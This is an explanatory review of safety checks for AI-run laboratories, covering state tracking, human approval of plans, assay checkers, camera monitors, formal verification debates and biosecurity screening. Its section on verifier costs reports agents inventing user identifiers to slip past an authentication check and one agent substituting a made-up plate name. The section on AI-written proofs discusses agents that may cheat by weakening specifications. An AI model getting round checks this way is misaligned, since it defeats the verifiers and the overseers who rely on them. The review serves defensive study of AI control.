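If a run fails halfway, a laboratory can restore its records but not the liquids it has already used. Restoring the records works the same way as in a bank, where the database restores both balances if the computer fails during a transfer between two accounts.

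UniLabOS, the platform from the water electrolysis example described earlier, uses transactions to track materials. Before a transfer, it checks the limits, the locks and the connections between the vessels. It updates the record only after the equipment, and a sensor if there is one, confirms that the transfer happened. If the confirmation fails, it restores the old record and reports an error.

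Suppose a pump is meant to move 10 mL from a bottle holding 50 mL to an empty flask, but stalls after 4 mL. The restored record lists 50 mL in the bottle and 0 mL in the flask, when they actually hold 46 mL and 4 mL. The next job might then treat the flask as empty. It would be safer to mark both amounts as unknown and block further use until someone measures them.

Pumping the 4 mL back works only if the flask was clean and empty. If the flask already held another chemical, the two have mixed and may have reacted. The laboratory then needs what Du and colleagues call a compensating action, such as cooling the mixture or discarding it. That action is a new physical step with its own risks, so it needs a check too.

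A lost message can cause a similar problem. If an agent orders 5 mL and the connection drops before the equipment replies, it may or may not have added the liquid. Sending the order again could bring the total to 10 mL, so the system should first check what the equipment did. It also should not report a step as cancelled until the equipment confirms that it has stopped.

*UniLabOS* reports one test of a lost connection, in a facility that makes and tests battery electrolytes. When the team disconnected the assembly station, the scheduler paused the tasks that depended on it, and another station kept working. After reconnection, the system reconciled the two sets of records. UniLabOS can also keep running queued tasks when the laboratory loses its connection to the cloud. This is useful for long experiments, but a remote stop command might not get through, so the laboratory also needs a way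 to stop them locally.

Safe-SDL presents UniLabOS as an example of its protocol, but the two use the abbreviation CRUTD differently. In UniLabOS it stands for create, read, update, transfer and delete, which are operations on a record. In Safe-SDL it stands for create, read, undergo, test and do, which are the protocol's steps before the final confirmation. UniLabOS validates, executes and confirms transfers, but its case studies do not test Safe-SDL's full sequence.

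### Approving a whole plan

Osprey, a framework from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, relies more on people. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025) describe its use at the Advanced Light Source, where a particle accelerator produces X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations. The agent writes a complete plan before it uses any tools, and an operator can approve, edit or reject the steps.

In one live experiment, a user asked how the size of the particle beam changes as certain magnetic devices open and close. The agent found the right controls among more than 10,000 channels, looked up the range of previous settings, and wrote a script to move the devices through 30 positions in each direction. It then ran the script and plotted the results, which showed that the beam size stayed stable, as it should. An expert would normally need a couple of hours to prepare such an experiment.

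A reviewer who sees the whole plan can notice problems that a check on single commands would miss, such as measurements in the wrong order. But when the agent wrote this plan, the script didn't exist yet and it had not looked up the range. Approving "write a script and run it" does not mean approving the script's contents, so Osprey can pause again to show the operator the generated code.

| | Osprey | UniLabOS |
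|---|---|---|
| Main check | A person reviews the plan and code | Software checks each transfer before and after it happens |
| What it can catch | A bad idea or a missing step | A missing connection, a conflict between jobs or a failed transfer |
| What it can miss | A change in the machine after approval | A harmful experiment in which every transfer is feasible |
| Test on real equipment | A live accelerator measurement | Four case studies |

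Osprey can save a paused task and resume it where it stopped. This restores the state of the software, but the accelerator may have changed while the plan was waiting for approval. Du and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a specific change and set of conditions, and checking it again just before execution. The trapped-ion gate's tokens meet part of this recommendation, because each is valid for only one exact script.

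Operators can also change Osprey's approval settings during a session by typing a command. At the Advanced Light Source, every step that controls the machine requires human approval. Elsewhere, approval is a hard limit only if the laboratory decides who may change these settings and prevents the agent from changing them. The Advanced Photon Source also uses Osprey, mostly to read data. When it allows an agent to change a machine setting, software checks the command against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each.

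### What a person's approval adds

People are most useful for catching problems the rules don't cover. A chemist might notice that a proposed reaction would produce gas too quickly for the relief valve, or that a measurement would use up the last of an irreplaceable sample. The checks on the Toronto agent would miss both problems, because every command could be within its limits.

Reviewers may start approving plans by habit. *Safe-SDL* warns that human oversight could become a "rubber-stamp function" as laboratories get faster and more complex, but it does not measure this. Neither Hellert and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report how often reviewers caught or missed a faulty plan. The closest evidence is the capture-the-flag study described earlier, in which people approved specifications too readily. Judging an experiment in one's own field may well be easier, so the study is a reason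 for concern but does not show how often laboratory reviewers make mistakes.

The number of approvals probably matters. Requiring the Toronto researcher to approve all 465 tool calls would have produced mostly trivial requests and stopped the work whenever the researcher was away. A single approval for the whole campaign leaves more time to read the request carefully, but a mistake in that approval affects every measurement that follows. A sensible compromise is to let software approve routine steps within fixed limits and to require a person's approval for new chemistry, changes to the limits and anything irreversible.

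Safe-SDL suggests giving a system more autonomy after it has completed hundreds of operations without an incident. But 300 clean runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the incident rate is below about 1%, and that limit applies to later runs only if they resemble the earlier ones. If a person approved each run, the reviewer may have prevented incidents, which could become more frequent once the reviewer is gone.

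A laboratory could test its reviewers by occasionally giving them a plan with a known fault, on a system not connected to the equipment. If they approve many of these plans, the laboratory should not rely on their approval as its last safeguard.

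## Failed experiments that pass equipment checks

An experiment can fail even if a careful reviewer approves the plan and every machine stays within its limits. A protocol can run safely but ruin the experiment, like the PCR protocol that passed PRISM's simulation with the seal still on the plate. A machine can also carry out a correct protocol badly, for example by dispensing only half of the liquid. Equipment limits catch neither problem, because nothing overheats or collides.

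An experiment can fail without the machine reporting an error. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls such failures "implicit". One of its examples is an incubator with an outdated calibration, which displays the right temperature while the chamber is at the wrong one. A person at the bench might notice the problem, but in an autonomous laboratory it can affect many experiments before anyone looks.

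Bad data does more harm when software uses it to choose the next experiment. Suppose an optimiser is comparing mixtures, and the pipette delivers only half the catalyst to the best one. The yield is low, so the optimiser moves on and may never try that mixture again. An error that makes a poor mixture look good is often less serious, because the optimiser returns to promising mixtures and a repeat can expose the mistake. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, a 2026 review, found that existing systems fail more often because their decisions become unreliable under real physical conditions than because their optimiser is slightly poor.

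### Rules about the assay

An assay is a test that detects or measures something, such as the amount of a protein in a sample. Many assays include controls, which are samples whose correct result is known in advance. In PCR, the no-template control is a well that receives everything except the DNA to be copied. If DNA appears there, something is contaminated and the other wells are suspect too.

One line of code can ruin this control:

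```
pipette.transfer(5, tubes, wells)
```

Suppose a protocol transfers liquid from seven tubes of DNA and then from a tube of water for the control. On the OT-2, an inexpensive liquid-handling robot made by Opentrons, a single transfer command uses the same tip for all eight tubes unless the programmer adds `new_tip="always"`. Reusing the tip carries DNA into the control. A check on equipment limits would still approve the command, because the volume is allowed and the wells exist.

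*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago that looks for errors that pass equipment checks but make the experiment fail. LabCompiler also looks for scientific mistakes, but in the written protocol. The first of the AEGIS system's two layers has 22 assay rules, such as "use a fresh tip between every DNA sample and the control". Other rules cover the order of steps, missing steps, and which liquid goes where. A language model receives the rules, a description of the OT-2 robot's commands, and the robot code. It identifies the type of assay, checks each rule, lists any affected wells, and decides whether the protocol passes.

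The team tested this layer on 24 protocols. Eleven came from Opentrons' tutorials and protocol library and were supposed to be correct. The other 13 each contained one planted error. Two of the official tutorials also contained an error, a reused tip, so the adjusted scores count 15 protocols as faulty and nine as sound.

With the rules, all five models tested found all 15 errors and differed only in their number of false alarms. The best three had one false alarm each, for an F1 of 0.97 out of 1.

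| Model | False alarms with the rules (of 9) | False alarms without the rules (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1 | 6 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (open model) | 1 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 |

Without the rules, the models still caught every planted error, but most also flagged nearly everything else. The team also tried the rules without a language model, by searching the code for fixed text patterns. This version missed five of the 15 errors and had an F1 of 0.74. Catching four of those five required following the code from one part to another, for example to see that a loop reuses a tip by default.

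These results show that the models can apply existing rules. Every planted error broke one of the 22 rules, so the test provides little evidence about errors that no rule covers. Setty and colleagues present it as a test of rule coverage, but they also conclude that this layer "never misses a real bug", which is too strong a claim to base on 15 errors. A checker that missed 18% of errors would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 15.

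A language model decides whether the code breaks a rule, so this layer is not a hard boundary. The models identify the assay partly from comments and variable names, so the same code could get a different verdict with different comments. If an agent wrote the code, it also wrote the comments and variable names.

The text patterns would give the same result every time, but they missed a third of the errors. A better deterministic check might first run the code in a simulator, as the trapped-ion gate does, and then apply the rules to the resulting list of commands. The list would show the same tip entering a DNA tube and then the control, no matter how the programmer had written the loop. The laboratory would still have to specify which well is the control. Setty and colleagues did not test this approach.

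### Filming the pipette

Liquid handlers from Hamilton and Tecan that cost $100,000 to $300,000 can detect many pipetting failures from the pressure in the tip. The OT-2 has no pressure sensor, so AEGIS's second layer films the pipette with an ordinary webcam.

For each transfer, the software crops the tip from four pictures, taken while it draws up liquid, on the way to the well, while it dispenses, and afterwards. A statistical model fitted to 26 normal transfers then reconstructs the cropped pictures from 15 basic patterns. A poor reconstruction means the transfer looks different from the normal ones.

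The team tested this score offline on recorded transfers from plates not used to fit the model. Average precision, which measures how well the score ranks failures above normal transfers, was 0.89. A random ranking would score about 0.58 on these data, so the pictures contain useful information.

The result was much worse once the system had to set a threshold and decide which transfers to flag. It flagged 23 of 36 failures (64%) but also 6 of 10 normal wells (60%), for an F1 of 0.71. Flagging every well would have given a higher F1, 0.88, so the score is not evidence that the threshold works. Ten normal wells are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate well.

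The score was better at detecting large errors than small ones. It detected all three cases in which the pipette dispensed only a quarter of the liquid, but only one of the three in which the pipette dispensed three quarters. It detected one of six air bubbles.

In live runs, AEGIS adds a second step. It assumes the first six wells are normal and uses their scores to set the usual range for that run. Transfers within this range pass without further review. AEGIS sends the pictures of any other transfer to Claude Opus 4.7, which assesses them from three perspectives, and pauses the robot if any assessment is a fail. The team also tried having Claude examine every transfer after the first six. They ran each condition five times and planted one failure in each run.

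| Planted failure | Caught in default mode | Caught when Claude examined every transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tip, red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested separately |
| Partial dispensing, red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispensing, yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispensing, water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up, red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

With so few runs, 3 of 5 is compatible with a true detection rate from 23% to 88%. The result for water matters most for a laboratory because many reagents are also colourless. Clear liquid in a clear tip is almost invisible from the side, and the webcam's low resolution makes this worse. Having Claude examine every transfer would raise the estimated cost of a 96-well plate from $1.63 to $10.33. That may be worth paying for coloured liquids, but the extra checks would hardly help with water.

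The OT-2 robot took about 13 seconds to stop after a failure. Collecting the pictures took 4 seconds and Claude's assessment took 5.5, and the robot then continued until it reached a point where it could pause. In these tests, it discarded the tip after each well, so it paused before reaching the next well. If a protocol uses one tip for several wells, the robot could contaminate the next well before it stops. The robot also keeps going unless AEGIS pauses it, so it would apparently continue unchecked if the camera software crashed.

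A model trained for this task might do better than a general one. *LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a simulated laboratory robot had made a mistake. GPT-5.4 answered correctly 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. A smaller model trained on such failures reached 91% in familiar scenes but only 71% when both the objects and the surroundings were new. A laboratory would therefore need to test such a model on its own bench and retest it after rearranging the equipment.

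### One failed transfer and three later approvals

An undetected failure also makes the laboratory's record wrong, and state-based checkers rely on that record. Suppose a pump should move all 10 mL of hydrochloric acid from flask A to empty flask B. The pump draws in air through a loose fitting and moves no acid, but it reports that it has finished. The record now lists A as empty and B as holding 10 mL of acid, although all the acid is still in A.

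| Next command | Why the checker approves it | What actually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 mL of sodium hydroxide solution to B to neutralise the acid | B contains acid, and the amounts match | B contains only sodium hydroxide solution |
| Heat B to 60 °C and measure the product | B contains 15 mL, and the rule requires at least 10 mL | B contains only 5 mL, less than the rule requires, and the measurement describes the wrong mixture |
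| Clean A with bleach | A is empty | Bleach meets 10 mL of acid and produces chlorine |

The checker applies every rule correctly, but the first command it approves spoils the sample, and the second produces false data, which an optimiser may use to choose the next experiment. The third endangers anyone nearby, even though it involves a flask that the first two never touched.

RABIT's comparison of expected and actual state would not help here if the pump can report only that it has finished. This is a common limitation. *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* describes robots in self-driving laboratories as generally working without feedback, on the assumption that every movement succeeds.

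The record can be wrong even before the first command. *Closing the loop* reports that people setting up runs on one real platform for growing bacteria sometimes misplaced or miscounted plates and tip racks. The robot arm then reached into empty slots or dropped items onto occupied ones. Having a second person check the setup reduced these errors, as did small lasers that pointed to where each item belonged.

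A monitor that catches some failures makes the record more accurate but not reliable. If one transfer in 100 failed and a camera caught 60% of the failures, roughly the rate AEGIS achieved with coloured dye, about one 96-well plate in three would still contain at least one undetected failure.

For dangerous combinations, the checker should require a measurement as well as a record. A balance under flask A would show that the flask's weight had not changed, and the checker could then block the bleach. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) similarly proposes that instruments report evidence of what they did in a form that software can check. Weighing every well of a plate after every transfer would be impractical, but a laboratory can weigh the few containers where an error could hurt someone.

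### Checking the results

Some failures show up only in the results. In the protein test by Choi and colleagues described earlier, the samples fell below the lowest calibration standard, so the measured concentrations were extrapolations. A fixed rule could reject any result outside the range of the standards or require the agent to repeat the test with different standards. AEGIS's first layer can't apply such a rule because it checks the code before there are any results.

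Controls can reveal a failure even when nobody knows its cause. The 2026 paper *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* describes ProtoPilot, an agent that put new DNA into bacteria. The DNA made them resistant to the antibiotic ampicillin, so bacteria without the DNA should have died on the negative-control plate, but colonies grew there. ProtoPilot attributed the growth to inactive ampicillin and too much liquid on the plates. It repeated the experiment with fresh plates and less liquid, and nothing grew on the control.

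ProtoPilot changed both things at once, so the repeat does not show which of them mattered. A fixed rule could still have rejected the first run based only on the number of colonies on the control plate. That rule would miss a failure that affected only one of the other plates. To catch that kind of failure, the laboratory would need to measure the same sample more than once.

### The dispute over the A-Lab's materials

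Even when the robots work correctly and the measurements are good, the software can draw the wrong conclusion. The A-Lab identifies its products by X-ray diffraction, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software compares this pattern with those expected from candidate compounds. In 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

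In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the published patterns and concluded that none of the materials was new. They praised the robotics but found at least one error in the analysis of 35 of the 36 syntheses that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes.

| Error | Syntheses affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
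| The expected pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team compared the pattern with a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| There is no evidence that the atoms are in the predicted order, and a known version has them in random order | 24 |
| The compound was already known | 3 |

The most common error concerns compounds in which two metals can occupy the same kind of position in the crystal. The predictions placed the metals in a regular arrangement, but in the known versions they are mixed at random. The two arrangements can produce almost the same X-ray pattern. Five of the products are related to the pigment Naples yellow, and Leeman and colleagues think they are versions that chemists had already described in the 1980s.

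Gerbrand Ceder, whose group built the A-Lab, responded in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he provided more data to support the results. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied formally in January 2026. In *Author Correction*, they explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. This analysis, which other scientists reviewed, confirmed 36 and left four inconclusive. These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined, which excluded partial successes and included two syntheses that needed human help. The corrected paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated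 synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports a success rate of 36 out of 57, or 63%.

The correction largely concedes the point about novelty. The two sides still judge success differently, because the corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful even if the metals are partly mixed at random, so a known version of the target can qualify.

The A-Lab also uses its X-ray results to choose what to try next. It stops working on a target once the software estimates that the target makes up more than half of the product. It records which compounds form along the way and skips recipes it predicts will produce the same ones, which can cut the number of recipes to test by up to 80%. If the software misidentified one of these compounds, the laboratory could rule out a good recipe without trying it. Szymanski and colleagues say the automated analysis is generally reliable for the main compound in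 a sample but may not identify mixtures conclusively.

Leeman and colleagues recommend checking whether known compounds can explain a pattern before attributing it to a new one. Software could enforce this with a fixed rule that allows a claim of novelty only if the new structure fits clearly better than any plausible known compound or mixture. For the tin compound among the five products related to Naples yellow, the predicted and known patterns are almost identical, so the rule would block the claim until another kind of measurement could tell them apart.

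## What a passed check guarantees

Every check described so far, from BioScript's proof about mixtures to a rule about colonies on a control plate, gives a guarantee of the same form:

A passed check guarantees that the stated property holds if the model matches the laboratory, the specification covers the hazard, the sensor readings are correct, and no command bypasses the checker.

A proof makes it certain that the conclusion follows if the four conditions are true, but a laboratory has to establish by measurement and inspection that they are.

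### When a condition fails

The section on physical limits describes a heated vessel in which a filter restricts the feed to keep the temperature at or below 80 °C. Each condition can fail in a different way in that vessel.

| Condition that fails | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model matches the laboratory | Limescale halves the cooling | The vessel passes 80 °C, although the proof contains no error |
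| The specification covers the hazard | The reaction gives off gas at 60 °C | The vessel bursts without ever reaching 80 °C |
| The sensors are right | The thermometer reads 10 °C too low | The filter holds the reading at 80 °C while the contents are at 90 °C |
| No command avoids the checker | A script opens its own connection to the pump | The filter cannot limit the feed |

The gas example is the hardest to catch in advance because the logged temperature stays within its limit, as the stated property requires, until the vessel bursts.

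The last condition is easy to forget because it concerns how the laboratory's systems are connected rather than the checker's logic. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) describes how to prove that an agent's tools use only the permissions on a declared list. The proof explicitly assumes that the software running the agent intercepts every tool call before it takes effect. In a laboratory, a forgotten maintenance login would break that assumption.

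New chemistry mainly makes the first two conditions harder to meet. The model needs new numbers for each reaction, such as how much heat a millilitre releases and the temperature at which the product starts to decompose. The specification depends on somebody thinking of the hazard, so it won't include a limit on gas if nobody expects the reaction to produce any. The thermometer and the network work in much the same way whatever is in the vessel, so a laboratory can test them with plain water, although a corrosive mixture can damage a probe.

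This is awkward for self-driving laboratories, which are often built to run new reactions. They can first measure the heat and gas that a very small sample releases. Measuring only its temperature is not enough, because a small sample loses heat easily and may stay cool when a litre of the same mixture would get hot.

### Why a proof gives no chance of harm

Suppose a laboratory estimates that, for one run, the model has a 1% chance of being wrong, the specification a 2% chance of missing a hazard, a sensor a 0.5% chance of being faulty, and a command a 0.1% chance of bypassing the checker. The chance of harm is then at most 1 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.6%. It is probably lower, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident. A proof removes a fifth risk, that the checker's reasoning is faulty, but the laboratory has to estimate the other four by other means.

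The risk from a wrong model also grows with the length of the run. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each step has an independent chance ε = 0.1% of departing from the model's prediction, the chance that every step matches is 90% for 100 steps but only 61% for 500. A laboratory can estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with many real runs, but it can only guess ε for a reaction it has never run.

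### The case for guaranteed limits

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that powerful AI systems come with conditional guarantees of this kind, built from three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. For the heated vessel, the world model is the equation for the temperature, the specification is the limit of 80 °C, and the verifier is the program that proves the filter keeps to that limit.

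Some researchers argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence, because testers can miss a serious failure. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

Two features of the proposal suit laboratories particularly well. The agent can remain a black box, because only its outputs have to pass the verifier. The world model and specification can also be kept when the agent is replaced. A vessel's pressure limit stays the same when the laboratory switches to a newer language model, whereas a record of how the old agent behaved may become useless.

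### What the critics say

The fullest criticism is Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers used a formal tool to show that the Mars rover Perseverance's landing software would not fail because of bugs in its own code, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 80% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to causes other than software.

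Nora Ammann, who contributed to the original paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be reliable without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 °C is correct whether the true value is 20 °C or 45 °C. Similarly, a proof for the heated vessel that covers every cooling rate from half to full strength does not depend on the exact rate, but it would not apply if the cooling water stopped completely.

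Ammann also recommends a runtime monitor that switches to a safer mode when measurements depart from the model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist, objected in the comments that a real guarantee would make a monitor pointless, and called the whole approach "vaporware".

The objection to monitoring seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on certain conditions and a monitor can test one of them. Suppose the filter assumes full cooling and feeds the vessel at its maximum rate. At 50 °C, the model predicts that the temperature will rise by 6 °C per minute. If limescale has halved the cooling, the temperature will rise by 7.5 °C per minute instead, and a monitor can detect the difference 30 °C below the limit. Closing the feed then stops the heating, at least if the reagent reacts immediately.

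The criticism that formal checks are vaporware is still partly justified for laboratories. Safe-ROS combined a proof with physical tests, but the tests used an inspection robot. BarrierBench and LLM2Cert proved their barrier functions for equations rather than physical equipment.

The critics' strongest examples come from biology. Dickson doubts that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless, since predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds says in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

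Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that is provably unable to make certain pathogens. One commenter called Dickson's criticism a straw man, saying this was all they proposed. The commenter is only half right, because Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an agent that verifies whether the risk from any given sequence is below a set bound, which is much closer to what Dickson attacks. They concede in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that have to be measured.

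Ammann proposes testing for something simpler than harm, such as whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would reject some useful gene therapies, and it covers only one way a sequence can be harmful. Ammann's co-author Steve Omohundro avoids prediction altogether by proposing that a biosafety board list the permitted sequences and that the synthesiser make nothing else. Proving that the synthesiser obeys the list would be an ordinary software problem.

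A commenter on a copy of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* explains that it is possible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. Proving that the program causes no harm anywhere is much harder, because it would first require a description of everything the program could harm. In a laboratory, it is likewise reasonable to try to prove that the feed never exceeds 3 millilitres per minute, but not that the experiment is safe.

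Dickson raises two further problems that are easier to manage in a laboratory than outside one. A prediction needs accurate starting conditions, which staff can check by weighing a flask or confirming that it is empty. A proof also has to describe the machine that is in the room. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but this won't reveal that a technician has fitted a stronger pump, so the laboratory also needs to inspect the machine after every repair.

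Hatfield-Dodds would rather people worked directly on what could go wrong than built a world model. For a chemist, these are largely the same task, since writing a specification begins with listing hazards. Ammann thinks the approach works best where the science is solid and small differences do not grow unpredictably. A well-studied reaction in a familiar vessel meets these conditions, but an untested reaction may not.

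### What strict checking costs

The time an exhaustive check takes grows exponentially with the length of the plan. In Metere's example, each tool call can use one of ten permitted capabilities or something outside the list, which makes 11 possibilities. Eight calls then have 11⁸, or about 214 million, possible sequences. A program that examined a million sequences per second would finish in under four minutes, but for 20 calls it would need about 21 million years.

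Real model checkers do much better than this by merging histories that lead to the same state. But they can still handle only short plans when an agent can change the plan as it goes. In a survey of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues report that existing systems verify plans of about 5 to 30 actions, which is fewer than it takes to fill a 96-well plate one well at a time.

Each added machine also multiplies the number of possible states. Two robot arms with a thousand states each have up to a million combined states. If one arm must be parked while the other moves, as in RABIT, there are only about two thousand. Such a rule can therefore speed up verification more than a faster solver would.

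Checks also run faster when they cover less. The time needed to check one fixed list of commands is roughly proportional to its length, and a monitor for the door rule only has to store which of three states it is in, however long the run. Dantas and colleagues report delays of milliseconds per rule for AgentSpec. However, such a monitor cannot determine whether the remaining steps will leave a reaction half-finished with no permitted way to complete it.

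The second drawback is false rejections, which a conservative model makes unavoidable, as with the filter designed for half-strength cooling. Even rare false rejections add up over a long run. If a checker wrongly blocks one safe command in 1,000, a run of 465 commands, the number of tool calls the Toronto agent made, has about a 37% chance of at least one unnecessary interruption. An interruption at three in the morning may waste the whole night's work.

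The third drawback is that a blocked agent may fail at its task or look for another way to do the same thing. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". In their study, agents handled transactions under a set of rules, and a checker blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. They often invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check, and when the checker blocked those too, they got stuck trying others.

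The study used two fairly small open models, and the 5% figure alone does not show how much is due to blocking and how much to the weakness of the models. Nobody has replicated the result, and Dantas and colleagues give it their lowest rating for certainty, as they do for seven of the nine main claims in their survey. None of the 38 studies involved a laboratory agent.

Laboratory tests have shown milder problems so far. Models corrected their protocols after PRISM's error messages, and LabEvolver's agents learned to propose fewer forbidden actions. But BioProAgent once replaced a missing plate with `plate_1`, which is close to inventing an identifier. A laboratory can guard against this by checking every name against a barcode on the physical plate.

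It may also help to offer the agent a permitted alternative. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which steers a model towards a compliant tool call as it writes the call. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task completion rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. These were retail and airline tasks, where one permitted refund may be as good as another. In a laboratory, the nearest permitted centrifuge speed can ruin the sample, so the system should report any substitution and let the agent or a person decide whether the experiment still makes sense.

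### When AI writes the proofs

Formal proofs used to need so much expert labour that few laboratories would have considered them, but that is changing quickly. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents wrote all the proofs and code for a set of verified checkers. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs.

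Anyone can confirm a solver's counterexample, such as a well that holds 22 microlitres, by adding up the volumes, but a bare report that no counterexample exists gives them nothing to check. Philipp therefore has the solver output its proof as a certificate, and a small checker program verifies each step. For most kinds of certificate, the agents wrote two checkers and proved both correct with different tools.

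The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers that Philipp needed to verify 20 software packages, three of which were the checkers themselves. In a separate test with another kind of solver, two checkers both accepted 15,662 proofs. The work also revealed errors in five solvers, which matters to a laboratory that relies on a solver to approve protocols. Four of them, including the widely used Z3, reported "no solution" when one existed, and the fifth produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it was given.

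Philipp assumes that the agents may cheat, for example by weakening a specification until it is trivial to prove. Once reviewers have approved a specification, the system does not let the agents that work from it make changes. When the team planted faults, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the surrounding tools that protect the process let attacks through in six places. The team then fixed all six.

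One of the faults was that an early version of a specification did not cover the message a proof checker printed. Somebody could swap two commands at the end of the checker so that it printed "verified" for every proof it had rejected, and the altered program still passed formal verification. Philipp extended the specification to cover the message, and notes that freezing a specification protects it from changes but does not make it correct.

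Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs much more than with models and specifications. AI has since helped with proofs, but the prediction about models and specifications is harder to judge. Dantas and colleagues report that GPT-4o wrote 96.1% of its planning problems in valid form but got only about a quarter of them right, and that the best specially trained model got 34.2% right. For temporal logic, an interactive tool from 2023 got between 44.4% and 86.1% right, depending on how it resolved ambiguities. Newer models do better, but LabGuard's mistranslated rules show that the problem persisted in 2026.

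AI can also help with specifications. Philipp uses separate agents to search for cases that a specification wrongly allows, and each case they find becomes a permanent test. A similar agent could search accident reports for hazards that a laboratory's rules omit. But Philipp's specifications concern mathematics, where "this formula has no solution" has one exact meaning. Laboratory rules can also depend on physical facts that aren't in any text, such as the heat released by an untested reaction, and somebody has to measure those.

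For a laboratory, easy proofs are most valuable in the small programs that stand between the agent and the equipment. The Safe-ROS team proved one version of its override program correct but ran another, written in Python. If AI can write verified code with little effort, there is less reason to run an unproved version. Most of the remaining work is then choosing the right limits and checking that the equipment's behavior matches the formal model.

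### Safe runs with dangerous aims

A liquid-handling robot can dispense a poison while staying within every limit on volume, heat and motion. No proof about the equipment will reveal whether a run serves a harmful purpose.

AutoDNA, which a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University presented in *Nature* in 2026, has made this concern more pressing. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes how AutoDNA's agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments and coordinate the instruments that carry them out. In separate demonstrations, the system stored a digital message in DNA and read it back, and improved a method of making DNA.

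AutoDNA simulates its instrument code before running it on the instruments, which can catch mistakes such as measuring a sample before loading it. In a commentary accompanying the paper, James Zou wrote that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity" and called for experiments to be screened before they run. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks worried that a user could start a run and then lose track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosecurity plan, with steps that a person must authorise and a way to pause experiments.

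The demonstrations do not show that a novice could do dangerous work with AutoDNA. Turner notes that people built the laboratory, prepared its reagents, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some results, and that the experiments involved no living cells or animals. But the person making the request did not need that expertise, so Turner expects such laboratories to make harmful work easier as well as useful research.

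Screening against a list is the most direct check on what an experiment uses or makes. For a chemical, software converts the name to a standard description of the molecule, so that "acetone" and "propanone" give the same result, and then looks it up. For DNA, it compares the sequence with a list of sequences of concern. Related organisms have slightly different sequences, so the software scores similarity and flags anything above a threshold, rather than requiring an exact match. It can then block the order or refer it to a person.

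Screening orders against a list of forbidden items is a symbolic check, and it can be a hard limit if every order is screened and the agent cannot edit the list. A pass shows only that the item did not match the list closely enough to raise a flag. The laboratory can instead list the items it permits, as Omohundro suggests.

| | List of forbidden items | List of permitted items |
|---|---|---|
| An item that is not on the list | Goes ahead | Is blocked |
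| Effect of leaving something out | A hazard can get through | Safe work stops |
| Best suited to | Research with many new materials | Routine work |

A list of permitted items gives much stronger protection, but a laboratory that designs new proteins would have to ask the board about almost every order. A list of forbidden items interferes less but cannot include a hazard that nobody has described yet. Similarity is also an imperfect guide to danger, because harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones. Lowering the similarity threshold catches more hazards but also rejects more harmless orders.

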